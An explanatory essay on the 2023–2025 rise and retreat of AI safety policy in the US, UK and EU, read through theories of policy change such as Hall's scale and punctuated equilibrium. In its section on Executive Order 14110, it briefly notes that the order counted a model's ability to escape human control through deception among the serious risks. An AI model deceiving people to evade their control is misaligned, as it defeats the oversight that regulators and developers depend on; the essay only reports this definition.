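# Why governments retreated from AI safety policy in 2025: what theories of policy change explain

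## What AI safety policy did governments build in 2023 and 2024, and what was undone in 2025?

AI safety policy deals with harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse by criminals or hostile states, or systems that people can no longer control. Few governments had any before 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several other governments set up testing bodies, wrote reporting rules and held summits about the risks. In 2025 governments reversed much of this. The US federal government revoked its main order on AI safety, renamed its testing institute and set out to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. The British government renamed its testing institute too and postponed a promised law.

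Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, called this a retreat and noted, as a small measure of it, that the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, did not use the word "safety" in their June 2025 statement on AI. Retreat is a useful name for that year's revoking, renaming and redirecting, most of it in Washington, but these acts differ in effect, since revoking an order can end a legal duty while renaming an office may end nothing.

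### What "safety" meant in 2023

The policies of 2023 focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The work was mainly to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, to get companies to tell the government what they were building and what the tests had found, and to agree with other countries on how to do the testing and reporting.

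Officials also used the word "safety" more broadly. The company pledges and the presidential order of 2023 covered bias, discrimination and privacy as well as weapons and hacking. In 2025, officials in London and Washington kept the testing institutes working on weapons and hacking but turned against much of the social agenda.

### What governments built in 2023 and 2024

The first American step was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of their eight pledges. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models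 to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated sound and pictures, and publish reports on what each model can and cannot do. The last two pledges, to research social risks and to use AI for problems such as cancer, were looser.

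Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that summer. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action".

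On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Most of the order instructed federal agencies. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. The Energy Department had the same time to develop a plan for tools that would check whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*) among documents that apply mainly to government and not to the private sector.

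Section 4.2 was the part of Biden's order that applied directly to companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

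Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the threshold for models covered those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

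Section 4.2 required companies only to report, not to hold back a model that did badly in a test. Its legal force came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents give directions to industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

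Two days after Biden signed, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and promised to keep meeting, but they took on no specific legal duties.

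On the second day a smaller group, without China, took up the more practical matter of testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and the main developers backed testing frontier models before and after release, with governments ensuring that outsiders did some of it. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose, building on a taskforce it had given £100 million earlier in the year. The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, in the same month.

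Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain set up its institute and hosted the summit but did not regulate the development of frontier models. Access depended on companies' goodwill, which was uneven. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers who had agreed to testing before release had yet to allow it (cited in Computer Weekly, *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The American institute did somewhat better that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it to evaluate their major models.

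Companies made firmer promises at the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each framework was to set out the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to link their safety institutes in a network.

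The European Union went further and passed a law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages over several years. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and places obligations on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry "systemic risk", and their makers must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that do not comply.

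California also came close to enacting a statute. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over failures that led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, almost four months before the change of president in Washington. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

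### What changed in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was item (ggg) in a list of 78 Biden actions revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section of that order is about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and the order mentions AI only in the title of Order 14110. The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to collect reports from developers of frontier models, and no other federal rule required developers to file them. Trump left older law in place. A White House notice to Congress in March confirmed that the 2015 national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, on which Biden had based his plans for tracking foreign customers of American cloud companies, remained in effect.

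Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaced Biden's policy with one "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump later wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy under this order, but he had already revoked it on 20 January.

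France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February and called it the AI Action Summit. It had more than 1,000 participants, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100. The subject had also changed. President Emmanuel Macron talked about investment and announced €109 billion. Vice President JD Vance opened by saying that he had come not to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity" (Stanford HAI, *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape*, 2025). He warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology, and he criticised European rules on online content and data.

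Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the Paris summit's closing declaration. The United States and Britain did not, and *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their reasons as very different. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment, while a British spokesperson wanted more clarity on global governance and more on national security. The Bletchley and Seoul summits had created no legal obligations, so no government gave one up in Paris. Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks, though according to CSIS none presented one in Paris.

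On 14 February, within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus concedes that this might look like a mere rebranding, but he notes that the institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the government had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, see a more serious change, from broad concern about existential risk to threats to national security. Both readings can be right, because the institute lost no legal power (it had none) and kept its interest in the most advanced models, but it narrowed its list of harms.

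The American renaming followed on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. (It became CAISSI in autumn 2026.) Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that the office would stay in NIST and that its staff would keep testing models and seeking voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He also gave the office the new job of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The office's legal basis remained as weak as before.

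On 23 July, the White House released the action plan that Trump had requested. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes its approach as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control in pursuit of American dominance. The plan lists actions for agencies to take and has no legal force of its own. Kraus reports that one recommendation was to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. The plan kept some safety concerns and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

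By then few federal rules remained, and the main target had become state ones. In July the Senate voted down a proposed ban on most state AI laws, and the states kept legislating. On 11 December Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It aims at preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can do so by a rule within the powers Congress has given it, but a president cannot do so simply by announcing a policy.

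So Trump worked indirectly. He told the attorney general to form a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with laws on that list would lose eligibility for part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and agencies were to look into attaching similar conditions to other grants. He asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt state ones, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. Existing state AI laws remained valid, but any state that enforced one now risked a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

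| Date | Event | Effect in law |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments at the White House | None; the companies may withdraw |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | Developers of the largest models must report to Commerce |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit; Britain launches its institute and the US announces one | None; testing depends on agreement |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | None; sixteen companies promise safety frameworks |
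| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding duties begin in stages |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | The bill dies |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | The reporting duty ends |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179 | Agencies must review what they did under Order 14110 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | None |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | None; narrower remit |
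| 3 June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | None; altered remit |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None until agencies act on it |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 | Lawsuits and funding conditions; no state law falls |

### How an order, a statute and a promise come undone

Biden created Order 14110 by signing it, and Trump revoked it the same way 448 days later, with no vote, hearing or waiting period. Formal regulations that an agency has issued under an order are harder to remove. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. Trump allowed for this in Order 14179 by telling agencies to "propose" a rescission where they could not carry one out at once. There was little to undo for the reporting duty, because Commerce had never finished its rule. A later president could likewise restore a reporting duty by signing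 a new order, provided that the Defense Production Act still gave the authority.

A federal statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress, in practice usually sixty votes in the Senate, and then the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Repealing a statute requires the same steps. CounselStack's copy of the US Code shows that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 still stands, while a note beneath it records that Trump revoked Order 14110. If Congress had written the reporting duty or the safety institute into law in 2024, Trump could have deprived them of money or staff, but he could not have abolished them on his first day.

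Changing the EU's AI Act takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so opponents mostly asked for more time. Forty-four European chief executives called for a delay, Sweden's prime minister wanted a pause, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. It had already withdrawn its draft directive on liability for harm from AI, which was much simpler because the draft had never become law.

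Voluntary commitments differ from other policies because a new government has nothing to repeal. Trump did not revoke the pledges of July 2023, and by their own terms they remain in effect, since the regulations meant to replace them never came. But such commitments can fade without being revoked. Kraus gives the example of the AI Elections Accord, a pledge by leading companies at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to curb AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Voluntary commitments have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives the public about its own practices, but only if the commission wants to bring the case.

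Trump could undo Biden's order in a day because it was easy to repeal, but that does not explain why he wanted to, why Macron and the British government moved in a similar direction, or why so little of the policy was in statute to begin with. Political scientists have four well-developed accounts of policy change that help address these questions. Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that policy changes little for long periods, then changes a lot at once when attention to an issue jumps and people come to see it differently. The advocacy coalition framework attributes change to rival alliances, each made up of officials, lobbyists, researchers and others who share beliefs about an issue, and to shocks that give one alliance an advantage. Theories of the structural power of business hold that firms have influence whether or not they lobby, because governments depend on private investment.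 Accounts based on ideas explain policy by how policymakers define the problem. On this view, a government that regards AI as a race will choose different goals and tools from one that regards it as a hazard.

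## Does a change of president explain the retreat?

The simplest explanation is that the White House changed hands. Democrats lost the presidential election of November 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), each president is generally free to amend, repeal or replace any earlier executive order. In the report's example, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in April 1992 to tell their workers that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. If the revocation of Biden's AI order was another routine reversal, then coalitions, business power and ideas add little to the explanation.

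### How often presidents revoke earlier orders

Most executive orders remain in force. In *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, Sharece Thrower (2017) asked why some last longer than others. She applied survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. In her theory, an order's lifespan depends partly on the circumstances of its signing and partly on later politics. For example, a president whose opponents control at least one house of Congress has to compromise more, so a successor has less reason to revoke the order. Her data supported the theory.

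*Executive action that lasts*, an article in the Journal of Public Policy, extends her data to January 2021 and covers nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents have revoked 26% of the non-ceremonial ones. They revoked only 21% of the orders that directly sold or moved government property or assigned staff to a purpose, compared with 30% of the rest. A successor gains little by revoking an order whose results he cannot reverse, though he may do it for show. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the government had already scrapped much of the equipment, and the revocation made no practical difference to what the police received.

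The same article estimates a baseline chance of 11% that a president revokes an order in the presidential term after its signing. The chance rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the new president comes from the other party, and by about 3 points if the signer's party controlled Congress at the time.

Biden signed Order 14110 when Republicans held the House, so only the first increase applies, which puts the chance of revocation at about 15%. This estimate is crude because both figures are averages over very different orders. The true risk was probably higher. Biden's order mostly gave agencies continuing duties, such as writing guidelines and collecting reports, which a successor can stop at once. It was also less than fifteen months old when Trump took office, so agencies had had little time to produce anything hard to undo. Still, judging by the historical record alone, the order was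 likely to survive.

That bet would have failed because January 2025 was so unusual. Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) describes a count by James Pfiffner and Josh Lee of the orders that new presidents reversed in their first thirty days. Nine presidents reversed three or fewer, and the highest figure was Obama's eight. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on changes to executive orders, reports that in their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's and Trump, in 2017, revoked eleven of Obama's.

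On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 67 executive orders and 11 memoranda in a single document, according to the list in the Federal Register (2025). The oldest dated from Biden's first day in office, and the newest, on hiring former AmeriCorps volunteers, was four days old. After a year, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or about 64%, according to The Washington Times (2026).

So a Biden order had a worse-than-even chance of lasting the year, whatever its subject. Biden had done something similar on a smaller scale. Of the 42 orders he signed in his first hundred days, Ballotpedia (2024) counted 21 that aimed to revoke Trump's actions. But a change of party by itself predicts only a modest rise in the risk of revocation. The replacement of Biden by Trump in particular predicts the revocation well, but that comes close to restating the event.

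Other findings help explain how the revocation happened. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents alter fewer earlier orders when they face a hostile Congress or high public disapproval, and Republicans controlled both houses in January 2025. The manuscript also argues that revoking an order takes less drafting and less bargaining among agencies than rewriting it. Consistent with this, Trump revoked Biden's AI order first, stated a new goal three days later, and published an action plan after six months.

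After revoking Biden's order on 20 January, Trump issued an order devoted entirely to AI. The new goal is therefore hard to explain as only a wish to undo what Biden had signed.

### How large was the change?

The number of revoked orders is a poor measure of how far policy moved. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, the political scientist Peter Hall (1993) proposed a scale for measuring policy change, based on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. He divided policy into goals, the tools for reaching them, and the settings of those tools. If the goal is to ease old people's money troubles, the tool might be a state pension and the setting would be the amount paid.

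A first-order change alters only the settings of a policy, as when the government raises the pension by a few pounds a week. Most adjustments in Britain's annual budgets were of this kind.

A second-order change uses a new tool to pursue the same goal. A government still worried about poverty in old age might pay pensioners' heating bills instead of raising their pensions. Hall's own examples include the "cash limits" that Britain introduced in 1976 to control public spending.

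A third-order change alters the goals as well, along with the tools and settings. The government might decide that its main aim is to keep older people in work, and rebuild the system around that. Hall's case was the British shift from Keynesian to monetarist economic policy. What counts for him is the hierarchy of goals, so a government can make a third-order change by putting an old goal on top, without inventing a new one. (How such shifts in thinking come about is the part of Hall's theory that belongs with explanations based on ideas.)

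Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, doubted that policy change needs these sharp boundaries. He compared yearly changes in the whole US federal budget, in 17 broad spending categories and in about 60 narrower ones. At each level he found many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, which suggested to him that a single process might produce them all. He may be right about the causes, but the scale is still useful for sorting acts by what they altered.

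| Act | What it altered | Place on Hall's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Order 14110, 20 January 2025 | Ended compulsory reporting by developers | Second order: a tool removed |
| Order 14179, 23 January | Put American dominance first; began a review of existing tools | Third order in its stated goal |
| British renaming, 14 February | Same testing, shorter list of harms | First order |
| American renaming, 3 June | Same testing; new task of opposing foreign regulation | Between first and second order |
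| AI Action Plan, 23 July | Repeated the new goal; recommended tools to agencies | Third order on paper |
| Order 14365, 11 December | Lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at state AI laws | Second order: new tools |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The British institute arguably gave up a goal, rather than just changing a setting, when it dropped bias. The American case is also hard to classify. In 2025 Trump changed the ranking of goals, removed the main compulsory tool and created new ones, which together look like a third-order change. But Hall meant wholesale change by that term, and the government kept its testing office working on much the same problems. The declared goals seem to have changed completely and the tools partly.

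### What survived 2025

The testing office is the clearest case of continuity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that CAISI's main role appeared largely unchanged. It would still test models, seek voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance on the security of AI systems and act as the industry's main contact in government. Voluntary agreements, like those reached with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, were therefore still official policy. Britain's institute also kept studying the most advanced models. Lists of duties can exaggerate continuity, however, because an office may keep all its tasks on paper but lose the staff to do them.

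The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a Washington think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, describes the same renaming as a refocusing on innovation. It adds that the new name might make it easier for Congress to write the office into law, because members had argued fiercely in the previous session over the old institute's powers. If this plausible guess about Congress is right, the new name protected the office's function, and Lutnick's hostile language about safety is a poor guide to what the office lost.

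Trump also kept the chief AI officers whom Biden had required in each federal agency. FedScoop also found continuity in the government's rules for its own use of AI and in the policy of offering federal land for data centres.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists policies that continued through Trump's first term, Biden's term and the start of Trump's second. All three administrations tried to shape global technical standards and deny China advanced chips, and all remained willing to talk to Beijing about a few critical matters. Trump's first administration began the chip controls in 2020, Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, and early in 2025 Trump's officials were signalling that they would simplify the controls rather than abolish them.

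Siddiqui and colleagues, writing in the first months of the new term, thought the most notable shift was in framing. They quote Vance's line that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Biden's laws survived better than his executive orders. His infrastructure act and his CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, were still intact after Trump's first year, as The Washington Times noted. State legislatures also kept their powers. R Street counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states, and congressional Republicans responded by proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected in July. A change of president explains this contrast well, because it gave Trump the power to issue and revoke executive orders but no Senate votes beyond those his party had won.

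### Where no new government took office

A change of president cannot explain policy shifts in places that had no such change, or the partial return of federal testing in 2026, when Trump was still president.

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 under a Labour government that had taken office the previous July. That government had promised to go further than its predecessor and regulate frontier AI, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that it had not yet done so. They trace a long British preference for light regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the existing rules sufficient and dismissed many fears about AI as out of line with reality. In a 2022 paper, the government told regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

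Before the excitement of 2023, British policy was mostly about bias, transparency and other present-day harms, and paid little attention to catastrophic risk. In 2025 the institute dropped bias and kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, so Britain was not simply returning to its old policy.

American politics may have influenced the British government indirectly. The renaming came 25 days after Trump's inauguration and three days after the end of the Paris summit, where Vance had attacked regulation and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign its declaration. A British government that wanted good relations with the new administration had a reason to drop the word "safety". But if that is what happened, a rule about presidents and their predecessors' orders doesn't explain why Britain cared so much about pleasing Washington.

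The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act without a change of Commission president. Ursula von der Leyen held that office both when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. Voters had elected a new European Parliament in between, and that Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, states that the aim was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

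The Omnibus mainly postponed deadlines, and the law firm Cooley lists the new dates. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools, lenders and police use to make decisions about people, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies whose systems were already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable labels on AI-generated content.

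The Omnibus lightened some duties as well as delaying them. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, and the Omnibus reworded this so that governments and the Commission help companies do it. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which already has its own safety law. Companies somewhat above the size limit for small businesses may now use simplified paperwork.

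However, Parliament and the member states rejected part of the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk, but the legislators kept a simpler version of the requirement. They also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material.

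Much of the delay came from missing official technical standards, which companies can follow to show that a high-risk system complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. The Commission would have had this problem whoever had won the American election.

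The EU lightened the paperwork and reworded the provision on staff training to reduce the burden on business, not because standards were missing. But its retreat is easy to overstate. Even the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

The Omnibus also left in force the part of the Act that most resembles Biden's reporting rule, the obligations on makers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on schedule in August 2026, and the Omnibus gave the office sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Europe instead postponed protections against unfair decisions in hiring, education, credit and policing, the social side of AI policy that London and Washington had also turned against.

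Evidence that the change began before November 2024 is thin. Newsom's veto that September is weak evidence of a general turn against regulation, because he objected to the bill's choice of models. Raposo connects the language of the Omnibus with Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, delivered the same month. The R Street Institute compares two Senate hearings. In May 2023 senators discussed licensing and new regulators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged them to regulate. In May 2025 the hearing was about winning a race with China, and Altman said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The mood changed a great deal between the hearings, but the comparison doesn't show whether the change began before the election, which also fell between them. R Street itself attributes part of Altman's shift to the new administration.

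### What a fuller theory must explain

A change of president explains when the American retreat began and why Trump could so easily revoke Biden's order. Any better theory has to explain both, as well as the following facts.

1. Biden's administration worked on the reporting rule for almost fifteen months without finishing it, and Trump ended the duty to report on his first day.
2. Most of the changes came within a year of Trump's inauguration, with few clear signs before the election.
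3. Governments changed their stated goals and the names of their institutes far more than they changed the work of testing models.
4. Presidential orders fell at once, while the US Senate refused to block state AI laws and the EU needed eight months to pass amendments that mostly postponed its rules.
5. Britain and the EU moved in a similar direction without a new government, though less far than the United States.

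## Was the retreat a sudden break of the kind punctuated equilibrium theory describes?

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the name of punctuated equilibrium theory from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. They argue that government policies behave in the same way. The retreat of 2025 seems to fit this pattern in its speed, since Trump revoked Biden's order in a day and officials in several countries changed their language about AI at about the same time. But the theory is about stable arrangements that resist pressure and then give way, and AI safety policy had probably not become stable by January 2025.

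### How a policy stays put, and how it breaks

A president or a legislature can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time. The thousands of others go to small groups of specialists, such as agency officials, committee members, lobbyists and researchers, who work on one subject for years and rarely make the news. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call it a "policy monopoly" when one such group controls its issue without serious competition.

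The group depends on a policy image, the shared way an issue is understood and judged, and on a venue, an institution with authority to decide. For American nuclear power after the Second World War, the image was economic progress and technical expertise, and the venues were the Atomic Energy Commission and a few congressional committees. Specialists made small adjustments, and critics who wanted more had nobody in authority to turn to. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback, because the system counteracts a disturbance as a thermostat counteracts a change in temperature.

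Critics can break the arrangement by changing the image and finding another venue. Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), a chapter from a public policy textbook, describes how this happened to nuclear power. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety. They argued their case at public hearings on plant licences, more congressional committees took an interest, and by the 1970s critical news articles had begun to outnumber favourable ones. Each newcomer gave others a reason to join, a process called positive feedback.

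A new image can take hold without much change in the facts. In Cairney's example, governments restrict tobacco when they think of smoking as a health problem and support the industry when they think of it as an economic matter, though they may know the same things about cancer and jobs in either case.

Attention can also build without an obvious trigger. In the late 1960s, American press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-author James True could not say which of the three trends set off the others. The trends later diverged, and crime policy returned to the specialists. According to the theory, however, the agencies and rules created in such a burst usually remain as the new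 status quo.

### Friction and the earthquake comparison

Friction is the cost and difficulty of reaching a decision in an institution. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig et al., 2009) explains its effect by comparing governments with the earth's crust. Friction holds two plates in place for a long time as they press against each other, until the pressure is great enough that they slip all at once. The earthquake is violent because of the built-up pressure, and it doesn't require an unusual push just before it. Similarly, governments ignore a growing problem until it passes some threshold of urgency, then rush to make up for lost time. An institution with more friction should therefore have longer calm periods and a larger share of extreme changes.

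The simplest evidence comes from the federal budget figures Baumgartner used to question Hall's scale. He plotted almost 4,000 yearly changes in the narrowest spending categories from 1947 to 2008. Most fell between a 5% cut and a 15% rise, forming a tall, narrow peak in the middle of the graph. Moderate changes were scarce, but there were far more huge changes than a bell curve would predict. Some increases were so large that he grouped the largest together at 150%.

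Kurtosis measures this shape. For changes that average zero, it is the average of their fourth powers divided by the square of the average of their squares. Suppose that out of a hundred such yearly changes, ninety-six are plus or minus 1 and four are plus or minus 10. The average square is (96 × 1 + 4 × 100) ÷ 100, or 4.96, and the average fourth power is (96 × 1 + 4 × 10,000) ÷ 100, or 400.96. Dividing 400.96 by 4.96² gives a kurtosis of about 16.3, compared with 3 for a normal distribution (the bell curve). Without the four large changes, it would be 1.

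The 2009 study calculated kurtosis for 32 data series on the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Some tracked elections and news coverage, which the researchers treated as inputs to government. Others tracked parliamentary questions, bills, laws and executive orders, and the rest tracked budgets, which take the most bargaining. All the series had higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, and kurtosis generally rose from inputs to budgets. Because a country's institutions all face the same wars, recessions and scandals, the researchers attributed the differences in kurtosis to the institutions themselves.

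They also reported L-kurtosis, a version that a single freak value affects less. For a normal distribution it is about 0.123. The American results include these:

| Series | What a decision takes | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential election results by county | Voters' choices | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | One signature | 12.17 | 0.25 |
| Statutes | Both houses of Congress and, normally, the president | 21.02 | 0.25 |
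| Spending in 62 budget categories | The whole budget process | 66.47 | 0.48 |

Budgets differ clearly from the other series on both measures, but the rest of the ranking is weaker than the study suggests. Executive orders and statutes have the same L-kurtosis, which Baumgartner and colleagues consider the more accurate measure. On that measure, the four American input series and the seven series on bills, hearings, orders and laws both average 0.26. The series also cover different periods, with total federal spending starting in 1800 and statutes in 1947.

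The study therefore gives good evidence that budgets change in jumps, but much less evidence that statutes do so more than executive orders. One person can obviously still sign an order faster than Congress can pass a law. But the data on orders record only how the share of orders devoted to each topic changed from year to year, so they can't show how often presidents reversed their predecessors.

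### Was 2023 or 2025 the punctuation?

The events of 2023 fit the theory's sequence fairly well. ChatGPT drew attention to AI, politicians adopted an image of AI as a danger, and the issue moved from technical agencies to the White House and a summit of 28 countries. Governments then created new organisations to deal with it. In 2025 the image changed again, to AI as a race, and the Trump White House became the main decision-maker. Policy changed greatly and quickly in both years, but a punctuation must follow a period of stability, and the one year between them was a short time for stability to develop.

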